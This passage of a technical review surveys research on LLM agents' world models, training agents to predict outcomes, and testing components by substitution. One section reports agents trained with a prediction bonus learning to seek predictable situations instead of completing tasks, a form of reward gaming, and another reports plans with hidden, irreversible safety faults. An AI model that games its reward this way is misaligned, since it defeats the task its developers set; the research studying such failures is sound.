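| The action alone | 57.4 | 47.4 |
| A predicted next state, in words | 54.0 | 48.2 |
| The real screen one step ahead | 57.5 | 46.8 |
| The real screens two steps ahead | 57.7 | 50.6 |

The real future gave no measurable benefit when the agent had a tutorial. Without a tutorial, only the two-step version helped, by about three points. The agent may already have learned from the tutorial what each action would do. If so, this matches the pattern in ALFWorld, where a prediction was useless if the scorer already had the information.

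Nguyen and colleagues favour another explanation, that the scorer reasons badly about the outcomes it is given. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash label the causes of 2,116 failed runs, but no person checked the labels. The most common cause was that the agent misjudged whether the task was complete, which agrees with Qian et al.'s finding that agents make poor use of an exact simulator. A placebo that swaps the screenshots among the actions could test the explanation directly. If the swap did not lower the success rate, the scorer would not be using the screenshots.

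### More accurate predictions, and a filter for doubtful ones

If simulations fail because they are inaccurate, making them more accurate should help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, improved a world model's predictions without training it. Their system, WorldEvolver, stores what happened after earlier actions and shows the world model the five cases most similar to the current one. When a prediction is wrong, a language model also writes a general rule for later predictions. With Gemma-4-26B, the share of observations predicted exactly rose from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld.

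The agent first drafts an action, receives the world model's prediction of its outcome, and may then revise the action. A filter can withhold predictions with low confidence, judged by the probabilities the world model assigned to the words in them. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of five attempts. ReAct and ReflAct both prompt an agent to reason before it acts, and ReflAct adds a reflection on the goal.

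| Agent | Game | No predictions (%) | All predictions (%) | Only confident predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ReAct | ALFWorld | 23.9 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct | ALFWorld | 26.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReAct | ScienceWorld | 44.4 | 46.7 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct | ScienceWorld | 42.2 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | ALFWorld | 49.3 | 43.3 | 50.7 |
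| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | ALFWorld | 50.0 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | ScienceWorld | 65.6 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | ScienceWorld | 60.0 | 62.2 | 63.3 |

Unfiltered predictions helped in four cases and hurt in four, lowering success by half a point on average. Filtered predictions raised it by an average of 2.4 points. They led to higher success than unfiltered predictions in all eight cases, which is the most consistent result in the table. The individual differences are small (2.2 points in ALFWorld is three tasks), and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

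Prediction accuracy and task success were only loosely connected in a control experiment. When Zhang and colleagues cleared the stored memories before each run, exact accuracy in ScienceWorld fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. When they cleared them before each task, the success of the agent with unfiltered predictions fell by only 1.1 points. The comparison is imperfect because the memories in the second test remained across the five attempts at a task, so the predictions were probably better than 20.7% by the later attempts. Still, the agent had few opportunities to benefit from accuracy, since even filtered predictions changed Gemma's draft action at only 5% to 17% of the steps where it received one.

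The study doesn't show whether the filter helps because it removes wrong predictions or because the agent sees fewer predictions overall. Comparing the filter with randomly withholding the same number of predictions would answer that.

### When the text overrides the evidence

The scorer in ALFWorld followed false notes as well as true ones. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) found in *Computation, Not Memory* that an agent can also follow a whole passage of reasoning that contradicts the history in its own prompt.

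Their agent has to move log files into an archive without moving a locked one. The first message lists the locked files. Later messages report that a file's lock has been switched but not whether it is now on or off, so the agent has to work that out from the history.

Mouseli and Moayedi made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B reasoned about each version and then chose a command. With its own reasoning, it never moved the locked file. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with the text it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, compared with 45 when the file really was unlocked. Qwen3.5-9B gave the same result, moving the file in 41 of 104 pairs both when its reasoning was replaced and when the file was unlocked.

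In a harder version, the lock had been switched once. Exchanging the reasoning raised the number of forbidden moves from 4 to 39 in 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B, but only from 7 to 12 in 303 pairs for Qwen3.5-9B. So the effect is not universal, even across two models from the same developer.

The state described in the reasoning mattered less than the reasoning's conclusion. When the researchers changed only the statements about the lock, the agent's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. With a correct table of all the locks but no reasoning, Qwen3-8B still made a forbidden move in 32% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 6% when it used its own reasoning. Anyone who tests a planner by altering its predicted states should therefore check whether the same text also recommends an action. SR2AM's plans contain both predictions and recommended actions, so changing only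 the expected outcome might leave the action unchanged and make the prediction look irrelevant.

The experiment also suggests that recalled observations, used in place of simulation to save compute, can mislead an agent once they are outdated. In ALFWorld, an old observation of an object's location remains true unless the agent moves the object, but here files can become locked without the agent doing anything. In 75 cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 cases when its prompt contained only past commands and observations, and in 31 when it also contained the outdated notes. When the model reasoned again with the notes still in its prompt, it moved the file in 21 cases.

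## Does training an agent to predict better make it act better?

Training a model to predict what its actions lead to might help it choose better actions, even if it never writes out a simulation. In experiments on small models, this kind of training does make agents more successful. But most of the improvement remains when the training rewards wrong predictions or gives rewards at random.

### Rewarding accurate predictions

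Yu, Peng and colleagues, in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, make the case for training on predictions. Their method uses a single model to predict and to act. The model first attempts some tasks, and each action becomes a training example together with the observation that followed it. The model then sees the history and the action again, reasons about them and writes the next state it expects. The prediction earns a reward if an embedding model $E$ places the predicted state $\hat s$ close enough to the observed state $s$:

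$$r=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }1-\cos(E(\hat s),E(s))<\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In ALFWorld, the limit $\tau$ is 0.2 and the model writes eight predictions for each example. Training makes each prediction more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the eight rewards, so the model learns from how its predictions compare with one another. If all eight predictions earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that example. This reinforcement learning method is called GRPO.

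The reward does not depend on whether the agent completes any task. The table shows how often the agents succeeded after training. They used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B in τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations.

| Training | ALFWorld (%) | τ²-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Reward for predictions | 32.6 | 38.8 |
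| Reward for completing tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Predictions first, then completing tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Yu and colleagues give two main reasons for crediting better predictions. First, the share of predictions that passed the blind human check rose from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% in τ²-Bench. Second, a model trained on the same data but rewarded only for well-formed output barely improved, which seems to rule out exposure to the environment and practice with the format as explanations.

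Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, repeated the ALFWorld experiment with similar results, although the two teams share some members. Training on predictions raised the success rate from 17.7% to 32.7%. When done before training on task rewards, it raised the final success rate from 78.3% to 84.4%.

### Training on the wrong outcomes

These comparisons don't show whether the predictions have to be right for the training to help. Che, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by training Qwen2.5-7B with three kinds of reward. With true targets, the reward measured how well a prediction matched the observation that followed. With mismatched targets, it measured how well the prediction matched a real observation from some other step. With random rewards, a coin flip determined whether a prediction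 was rewarded.

All three used the same prompts, starting model and number of training steps. Comparing true with mismatched targets therefore isolates the effect of training on the correct outcome. Comparing random rewards with no training shows what the procedure does when the reward contains no information about the environment.

The experimenters ran the agents 64 times on each ALFWorld task, with a prompt that listed the allowed actions at every step. A separate language model judged the predictions.

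| Training | Correct predictions (%) | Success in a single attempt (%) | Tasks solved within 64 attempts (%) | Steps spent in loops (%) | Steps with no executed action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 | 24.69 | 63.28 |
| True targets | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 | 3.26 | 19.35 |
| Mismatched targets | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 | 2.13 | 14.27 |
| Random rewards | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 | 1.92 | 19.50 |

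Training on mismatched targets made the model's predictions much worse than before training, yet it produced 89% of the single-attempt gain that true targets produced. Random rewards produced 73% of that gain. Better predictions therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

With a single attempt at each task, agents trained on true targets still scored 2.75 points higher than those trained on mismatched targets and 6.9 points higher than those trained on random rewards. The advantage over mismatched targets disappeared with eight attempts at each task, and the agent trained on random rewards solved the most tasks within 64 attempts. Training on true targets apparently made the agent more reliable, which is useful when it runs only once, but did not widen the range of tasks it could solve.

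A second training method, which used no rewards, gave a similar result. It trained the model to match the word probabilities of a fixed copy of itself that received either the true outcome or a mismatched one. Single-attempt success was 29.3% with true outcomes and 26.7% with mismatched ones.

Che and colleagues also shuffled the scores among the eight predictions for each example, so that a good prediction could receive a bad one's score. With true targets, shuffling reduced single-attempt success from 37.3% to 28.4%, a drop equal to about a third of the gain from training. With mismatched targets, it reduced success from 34.6% to 31.7% but raised prediction accuracy from 27% to 50%. Consistent scoring evidently helps the agent even when the targets are mismatched.

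### When the agent has to write its own actions

Without the list of allowed actions, true targets did worst of the three. The table shows these results alongside those from ScienceWorld, which doesn't provide such a list.

| Training | ALFWorld: single attempt (%) | ALFWorld: within 64 (%) | ScienceWorld: correct predictions (%) | ScienceWorld: single attempt (%) | ScienceWorld: within 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
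| None | 0.02 | 1.09 | 36.67 | 0.73 | 9.50 |
| True targets | 8.95 | 52.92 | 71.67 | 1.65 | 11.50 |
| Mismatched targets | 14.52 | 70.80 | 10.08 | 1.14 | 14.50 |
| Random rewards | 14.34 | 74.09 | 33.92 | 1.25 | 16.00 |

In ALFWorld, the agent trained on true targets failed to execute an action on 65% of its steps, compared with 50% for the agent trained on mismatched targets. Predicting what a command will do is evidently a different skill from writing a command the game accepts.

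In ScienceWorld, training with true targets nearly doubled prediction accuracy but added only 4 solved tasks out of 200. Training with mismatched targets added 10, and training with random rewards added 13. All the agents succeeded in fewer than 2% of single attempts, so this environment was too hard to show much about reliability.

### Why random rewards can help

Che and colleagues suggest that training makes the model consider more actions and repeat itself less. Steps spent in loops fell from 25% to about 3% or less, which is strong evidence of less repetition. The evidence that the model considers more actions is weaker. The untrained model compared several candidates in 7.7% of sampled steps, and the trained ones did so in 9.7% to 12.7%. Each of these percentages comes from 300 steps, so the smallest increase is six steps. When the researchers reviewed 60 steps that the labelling model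 had marked as a change of mind, they confirmed only 40.

Part of the gain may come simply from the trained models carrying out more actions, which gives them more chances to finish the game. Even when given the list, the untrained model failed to execute an action on 63% of its steps. Based on the average length of a game, it carried out about 11 actions per game, while the trained models carried out 19 to 21.

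Random rewards carry no information about which behaviour is good, but training on them still changes a model. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that some of these changes strengthen useful behaviour that the model can already produce but rarely uses. They trained an earlier and a later version of the same model on identical answers to arithmetic problems, with identical random rewards, so any difference in improvement must come from what each version had already learned. The later version improved by 13.7 points on average and the earlier one by 2.9.

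This could also explain why the format-only control of Yu and colleagues reached just 15.1% while random rewards reached 30.4%. Once all eight predictions have the correct format, they earn the same reward, and the advantage is zero. Eight coin-flip rewards are identical in only one of 128 examples on average, so random rewards keep producing updates. The format-only model probably had the same number of training steps but far fewer that changed it, which would make it a poor control. Counting the examples with a nonzero advantage in each version would show whether this happened.

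Random rewards also give erratic results. In one group of 16 runs, Mao and colleagues found an average gain of 4.5 points, but one run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. Che and colleagues report one result per condition, and their error bars account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs. The 2.75-point gap between true and mismatched targets may therefore be noise. Chance is much less likely to explain the large gains in ALFWorld, which appeared under every kind of training.

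The choice of model may also matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The audited model is also from the Qwen2.5 family, but the effect is not unique to that family, because Mao and colleagues used versions of OLMo-2 in their experiment.

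### Predicting while learning the task

Adding a prediction reward to the task reward can severely harm an agent's task performance. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave agents a small bonus during task training when their predictions of the next observation became more accurate. In ALFWorld, every run that kept this bonus under standard GRPO produced an agent that predicted perfectly but solved almost no tasks. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't simply stay in a dark room.

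The cause is the division by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards differ mainly in the bonus. Let $s_i$ be the bonus points of attempt $i$, $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ their mean and standard deviation, and $\lambda$ the weight of the bonus. Leaving aside a small penalty for invalid actions, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda s_i-\lambda\bar s}{\lambda\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

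The bonus's weight cancels out in the division, so making the bonus ten times smaller did not prevent the collapse. The agent learned to seek predictable situations instead of completing tasks. Without the division, agents solved 52.9% of tasks with the bonus and 57.9% without it, so the bonus had no measurable benefit even when it was harmless.

Yu and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the actions in its examples are already fixed. The model can earn a reward only by predicting their results, not by choosing actions whose results are easy to predict.

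Alongside task training, Wang also taught prediction in a separate exercise, where the model learned to reproduce a short description of the next state. In a placebo version, the descriptions came from other steps. The table shows ALFWorld success for Qwen3-4B in two pairs of runs.

| Extra exercise | First run (%) | Second run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 40.7 |
| True descriptions | 68.6 | 57.9 |
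| Shuffled descriptions | 81.4 | 67.9 |

Strings of unrelated words did even better, at 87.1% in a single run. Extra training without an exercise gave 48.6%, so more computation alone doesn't explain the gains. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs with true descriptions fell to zero and the third reached 85.0%. That model's only run with shuffled descriptions reached 79.3%. These are few runs on one family of models, but the results are consistent with the audit's finding that the exercise can help without correct content.

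### Where correct predictions may still matter

Learning to predict can also prepare a model for later training. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026), a model learns from recorded terminal sessions both to write commands and to predict the terminal's replies. At first this did not help. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 7.9% of single attempts at new terminal tasks, compared with 9.2% for a model that learned only to write commands.

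The benefit appeared after reinforcement learning on tasks. The smaller model then succeeded on 7.2% of single attempts with reply prediction and 5.6% without it. For the larger model, reply prediction lowered single-attempt success from 12.3% to 11.0% but raised the share of tasks solved within 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%. Che and colleagues also cite a Rubik's Cube study in which models with a more accurate internal representation of the cube gained more from later reinforcement learning.

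The strongest practical result of Yu and colleagues is that practising predictions before task training raised success after it by 6.9 points in ALFWorld. Their audit stops before task training, so it does not test whether practising with mismatched targets would produce the same gain.

The audit's measure of accuracy is also narrow. The judge ignores details that the agent could not have known, such as which objects lie on a countertop it has not visited. A model that had learned where people usually keep knives would get no credit for it, although this knowledge helps in ALFWorld. However, mismatched targets also break the link between places and their usual contents, and they hardly reduced success, which is measured without the judge.

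The audit's weak starting point is a larger concern. In tests by Yu and colleagues, an untrained Qwen3-8B solved 37.7% of ALFWorld tasks, slightly more than the audit's best trained model. Much of the training may therefore have corrected faults that a newer model of similar size does not have. On τ²-Bench, however, the stronger starting models gained substantially from predictive training, while Qwen2.5-7B benefited little. Predicting a tool's reply requires knowing how the tool works, so correct targets may matter more there.

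The only other environment in the audit is VisualWebArena, where the agent sees web tasks as screenshots. Random rewards raised the number of tasks solved within 64 attempts from 70 to 80 out of 201. Che and colleagues present this as a simpler way to train such agents, because it needs no second model to describe the screenshots. But they did not train a version on true targets, so we can't tell whether those would have helped more.

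## What does exchanging one component at a time show?

Component substitution tests which component limits an agent's success. The experimenter replaces one component, keeps the rest of the agent the same, repeats the tasks and measures the change in success. Training can't identify the limiting component because it changes a whole network at once.

The new component can be perfect, or it can be stronger or weaker than the old one. Using the real environment as the world model shows how the agent would do with perfect predictions. Using a stronger language model as the planner shows what a developer could gain from a model that already exists, and using a weaker one shows how much the agent depends on good planning.

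Scoring a component against a reference shows how often it makes mistakes, while exchanging it for another shows how much those mistakes matter to a particular agent. The results can differ because a component's effect depends on the others. For example, a poor plan does little harm if the actor detects the problem and recovers, and even an excellent plan is useless to an actor that can't carry it out.

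### Two agents with the same success and cost

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks and can write one plan per task. On the 50 hard tasks, an agent succeeds 40% of the time without a plan and 80% with a good one. On the 50 easy tasks, it succeeds 80% of the time either way.

Agent A predicts well but plans at the wrong moments, in 40 of the easy tasks and only 10 of the hard ones. Agent B plans in all the hard tasks and none of the easy ones, but it predicts badly, so its plans raise its success rate in the hard tasks only from 40% to 48%. Each agent writes 50 plans and solves 64 tasks on average, and both use the same number of tokens. In the table, the tokens for one plan are valued at 0.02 of a solved task.

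| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 64 | 64 |
| Plans written | 50 | 50 |
| Agreement with the hindsight oracle | 20% | 100% |
| Total regret (in solved tasks) | 16 | 0 |
| Decision-relevant predictions that come true (assumed) | 90% | 55% |
| Tasks solved when forced to plan every time | 80 | 64 |
| Tasks solved with the other agent's regulator | 80 | 60.8 |
| Tasks solved with the other agent's planner | 60.8 | 80 |

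Agent A needs a better regulator. Until it has one, a rule to plan every time would help it solve 16 more tasks but require 50 extra plans. The same rule would double agent B's planning without helping it solve any more tasks. Agent B needs better predictions, and retraining its regulator would be wasted effort.

The regulator's score also depends on the planner. If agent B's plans raised success by only one percentage point, the gain would not justify the tokens they use. The oracle would then never plan, and agent B's agreement with the oracle would fall to 50% although its regulator had not changed. An experimenter should therefore also score the regulator with a good planner.

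The four combinations of regulator and planner show why the effects of separate exchanges need not add up.

| | Poor planner | Good planner |
|---|---|---|
| Poor regulator | 60.8 | 64 |
| Good regulator | 64 | 80 |

Improving either component of the worst combination adds 3.2 tasks, but improving both adds 19.2. Weakening either component of the best combination loses 16 tasks, but weakening both loses only 19.2. Good plans help only on the hard tasks, where a poor regulator rarely triggers planning. When components depend on each other like this, exchanging one at a time underestimates its effect in a weak agent and overestimates it in a strong one.

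### A weaker model in one role

*PSE* (Cao and Liu, November 2026) divides each of an agent's turns into three roles. Planning determines whether the agent searches for tools, uses one or finishes. Selection picks a tool from those found so far, and execution fills in its arguments. Selection and execution cannot change earlier choices, and no other model repairs an invalid reply.

Cao and Liu gave all three roles to Claude Opus 5.5, then handed one role at a time to a weaker model. They used 600 simulated business tasks from the AutomationBench benchmark, with one run per task. Every version started from the same state but then followed its own course, so the results include the later effects of early mistakes. The counts below are calculated from the success rates in the paper's results table.

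| Role given to the weaker model | Solved with Haiku 5.5 (of 600) | Solved with Sonnet 5.5 (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 196 |
| Planning | 115 | 169 |
| Selection | 156 | 189 |
| Execution | 136 | 181 |
| Weaker model throughout | 81 | 153 |

Success rates fell most when a weaker model did the planning. With Haiku, the difference between using it for planning and using it for execution was only 21 tasks, which could be chance. But with both weaker models, planning had the lowest success rate, or tied for it, in all six business domains, so the ranking is probably right. The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table (for planning with Haiku, a fall from 29% to 15% instead of 33% to 19%), but the same ranking.

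Cao and Liu use "planning" to mean choosing whether to search, act or stop. This involves no explicit prediction of outcomes and is closer to what a regulator does. Their result therefore suggests that weaker models are worst at deciding what kind of step comes next, but it provides little evidence about how well they predict.

The losses from exchanging single components are not additive. Exchanging one component at a time for Haiku loses 181 tasks in total across the three roles, but using Haiku in all three loses only 115, because a task that already fails can't fail again. If each weaker component independently kept the same fraction of successes as it does when exchanged alone, Haiku throughout would solve about 64 tasks and Sonnet about 150. The measured figures are 81 and 153, much closer to these estimates than to those from adding the losses.

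Dividing an agent can change its performance even when no component is exchanged. For example, separate calls may lose an idea that a single chain of thought would have kept. Cao and Liu therefore also ran the undivided agent, and they say they compared every exchange with the divided agent that uses Opus in all roles. However, they report only one score for Opus without extra instructions, so the effect of the division is unknown. If the scores for agents that use only Haiku or only Sonnet come from undivided agents, the comparison of losses also includes the effect of the division.

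Cao and Liu also gave undivided agents a list of each domain's tools and a description of its usual workflows. Success rose from 33% to 55% for Opus and from 14% to 38% for Haiku. They conclude that a lack of domain knowledge limits planning. This is plausible, but the list also removed the need to search for tools, and it came from the tools specified for the test tasks.

### A stronger model in one role

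In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made exchanges in the opposite direction, replacing a small model with a stronger one. Their agent has modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, which all initially run on Llama-3-8B. They tested all 16 ways of assigning the two models to the four modules.

With Llama in every role, the agent solved 21.6% of 250 algebra problems. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama only as the planner, the agent solved 18.4%. The eight-problem drop could be due to chance, but a better planner did not help by itself. Also using Claude for the action module raised success to 63.2%, and using it for the reasoning module as well raised success to 78.0%.

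To give each module a single number, the researchers used the Shapley value, which is the average gain from exchanging a module over every order in which one could exchange them all:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n$ modules, $S$ is the set already exchanged and $v(S)$ is the resulting success rate. The values always add up to the total gain. In the invented example, the planner and the regulator would each have a value of 9.6 tasks, the average of 3.2 and 16. But a developer who can make only one repair to the weakest agent would gain 3.2 tasks, so the average is a poor guide to what to do first.

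For Claude on all the mathematics problems, the action module's value was 44.2 percentage points and the planning module's was 3.8. This doesn't contradict *PSE*, because the planning module here breaks the task into steps for the other modules and works inside a much weaker agent, whose actor may fail to carry out a good plan.

Yang and colleagues also compared substitution with direct scoring. They took 2,180 single steps from successful algebra runs, then had each model answer them and another language model rate the answers. Across models, the ratings correlated with the Shapley values at 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action. The two methods ranked the models broadly alike, though the comparison covered only steps from successful runs.

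The rankings also depended on the surrounding agent. When the researchers used GPT-3.5 instead of Llama as the default in a robot task, 72% of model pairs kept their order as planners, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Adding up the components' separate effects can sometimes be a good approximation of their combined effect. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five prompt components with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. A formula that gave each component a fixed effect explained 92% of the variation in scores. But tool use alone accounted for about 86%, and agents without it also lacked the command for submitting an answer. The good fit therefore shows little about how the other components interact.

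### A perfect predictor

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, October 2026) replaces an agent's learned predictor with the true simulator. The agent controls simple robots and games from images and contains no language model, but its parts are easy to separate. An encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, and the predictor estimates how a sequence of actions would change them. The planner tries 300 sequences at a time, ranks them by how close their predicted end is to the goal, and refines its choice over 30 rounds.

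The simulator carried out every candidate sequence from a copy of the current state, and the encoder processed the resulting image. The researchers ran this test with two measures of distance to the goal. The first is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The second, their proposed improvement, adds up short distances between similar states from the training data. The table shows success in 100 episodes for each setting.

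| Task and distance of goal | Straight line, learned predictor (%) | Straight line, simulator (%) | Short hops, learned predictor (%) | Short hops, simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between rooms, 25 steps | 92 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Moving between rooms, 75 steps | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 |
| Moving a cube, 100 steps | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 |
| Pushing a block, 50 steps | 43 | 58 | 61 | 84 |
| Pushing a block, 100 steps | 14 | 13 | 28 | 36 |

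In the cube task, perfect predictions added 7 points with the old distance measure and 24 with the new one. The old measure was poor and prevented most of the benefit, so a developer who exchanged only the predictor would have wrongly concluded that prediction was a minor problem.

Perfect predictions even lowered success between rooms when the planner used straight-line distance. At 25 steps, the agent failed 16 episodes with the simulator, 11 of which it had solved with the learned predictor. In all 11, the agent using the simulator stopped beside the doorway because the route to the goal would first have taken it farther away in a straight line. The researchers suggest that the learned predictor's errors sometimes made moving on look better than staying. The drop at any one distance could be chance, but it appeared at all three distances tested. When errors compensate for each other like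 this, repairing one component can make the agent worse.

Even with perfect predictions and the better distance measure, the agent failed 26% of the cube episodes and 64% of the longest pushing episodes. The researchers suspect that the encoder represents some very different situations as similar. For example, a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the one holding the cube can lift it. They did not test this separately. The search could also have caused failures, because the planner still looked only 25 steps ahead.

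*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) specifies the same exchange for a language-model planner in two small games, but reports no results. The closest evidence for language models comes from Qian et al. and Nguyen et al., whose agents improved little when given true outcomes, so inaccurate prediction was not the main obstacle for those agents either.

### Correct parts and successful wholes

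*Imaging-101* compares scores for an agent's plan and code with its success on whole tasks. Chen, Ying and colleagues (July 2026) collected 57 tasks in which a model must reconstruct an image from scientific measurements, such as a CT scan from X-ray data. In one test, experts judged the model's plan. In a second, the model received a correct plan and wrote the individual functions, which automatic tests then checked. In a third, it had to plan and program each task by itself. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in the third test.

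| | Correct plan | Wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| All functions correct | 5 of 7 (71%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Some functions wrong | 8 of 22 (36%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |

Success was 31 percentage points higher with a correct plan than with a wrong one, and 21 points higher with correct functions than with faulty ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that planning matters more. But the standard errors of these differences are about 11 and 15 points, so the data don't show which matters more. The comparison also didn't involve exchanging any components, so a difficult task may cause both a wrong plan and a program that would have failed even with a correct plan.

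The model had failed at least one function test in 11 of its 17 successes. One reason is that the tests require functions to use the same numerical conventions as the reference program. A function that uses a different scale fails its test, but the whole program can still work if the other functions use that scale too. Such differences in convention were the most common cause of failed modules across all seven models tested, at 42%. When working on the whole task, the agent could also read error messages and revise its program up to five times.

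A wrong plan can also succeed because the test is easy. In a task about a changing black hole, the plan left out the method for tracking movement between frames. The program passed anyway because the black hole in the test data changed slowly.

### Faults that success rates miss

An agent can recover only from faults it notices, and a substitution test misses any fault that its measure of success leaves out. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, June 2026) shows how much this matters for plans. It used a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects to check plans that language models wrote for 100 cooking tasks.

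An immediate fault, such as trying to chop without holding a knife, blocks the action, while a hidden fault lets it go ahead. For example, a plan may call for cutting raw chicken on a board and then using the unwashed board for salad. This fault is also irreversible, because no later step can make the salad safe.

| Model | Plans with any fault (%) | Immediate (%) | Hidden (%) | Irreversible (%) |
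|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote almost the same small number of faultless plans, but hidden faults were nearly twice as common in GPT-5.4's plans. The researchers then varied how GPT-5.4 planned.

| Method | Immediate faults per plan | Hidden faults per plan | Faultless plans (%) |
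|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13 |
| One step at a time, with feedback (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Whole plan, predicting state changes | 0.69 | 1.13 | not reported |
| Whole plan, checking for hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 | not reported |
| Whole plan, predictions and checks | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54 |

With step-by-step feedback, hidden faults rose by 78%, although the planner would look almost perfect if only blocked actions were counted. Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback doesn't reveal hidden faults, while the extra actions create more chances to cause them.

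Predicting state changes removed most immediate faults but no hidden ones. Checking for hazards halved the hidden faults. A planner can predict where every object will be and still not check whether the board is clean. These figures depend on which hazards the researchers built into their kitchen, and an agent for other work would need its own list of hazards.

### Agents without separable parts

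The main objection to exchanging components is that many agents have no separate regulator or planner. In these agents, a single network produces one continuous stretch of reasoning, and any boundary between deciding to plan, planning and acting is an interpretation.

The objection limits substitution more than it limits the other tests, because branching and comparing predictions with outcomes both work on an undivided agent. In the invented example, forcing both agents to plan every time was enough to distinguish them. An experimenter can also exchange text instead of components, as Chen and Chen did when they gave Llama-8B the simulations Qwen-27B had written.

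Some developers build agents whose parts are separate from the start. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) describes an agent with distinct layers for tracking beliefs, planning, reflecting and revising. Adding the planning layer to a version that only tracked beliefs raised its win rate by 24.1 percentage points without any calls to a language model. This comparison clearly measures the effect of one layer, but not what planning contributes inside a single network. Deng and colleagues also used separately prompted modules to produce the training examples for their smaller SR2AM model. Anyone could exchange those modules, but the trained network does not contain them.

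A second language model can also mark where the agent decided to plan, as one did on finished transcripts for the larger SR2AM. Such labels are useful for training but risky for testing, because the annotating model's input includes what happened next. If a search failed, the model may mark the step before it as one that needed a plan, so the label would describe what the agent should have done rather than what it decided.

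A fairer procedure would use at least two annotators, show them only the text up to the decision, and report how often they agree. It should also test whether the marked text affects the agent. If removing a supposed plan never changes the next action, the label is weak evidence of how the agent chose that action.

An explicit plan may not guide the agent either. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may depart from its stated plan or follow an unsuitable one. They had models choose one of four planning modes and used an executor that matched the choice. This greatly reduced the gap between the declared plan and its execution, but the models still did not reliably choose the best mode.

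Even clearly separate parts can be tested in situations that the whole agent never reaches. *Imaging-101* tests functions from a correct plan, but an agent that writes a different plan may never need those functions. Yang and colleagues scored single steps only from successful runs, so these steps rarely show how a model behaves after a serious mistake.

Suppose a planner is wrong at 2% of the decision points on the usual route and at 40% of those that follow a mistake. If 5% of the agent's decision points follow a mistake, the planner is wrong 3.9% of the time. If a worse actor raises that share to 50%, the same planner is wrong 21% of the time. A test on successful runs would give a planner error rate of 2% for both agents.

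*PSE* avoids this problem by letting each version continue from its own actions. But once those actions differ, the versions face different situations, and the final score no longer shows where the weaker model went wrong. An experimenter can address both problems by running the whole agent after each exchange, collecting new decision points from those runs, and scoring the old and new components on them.
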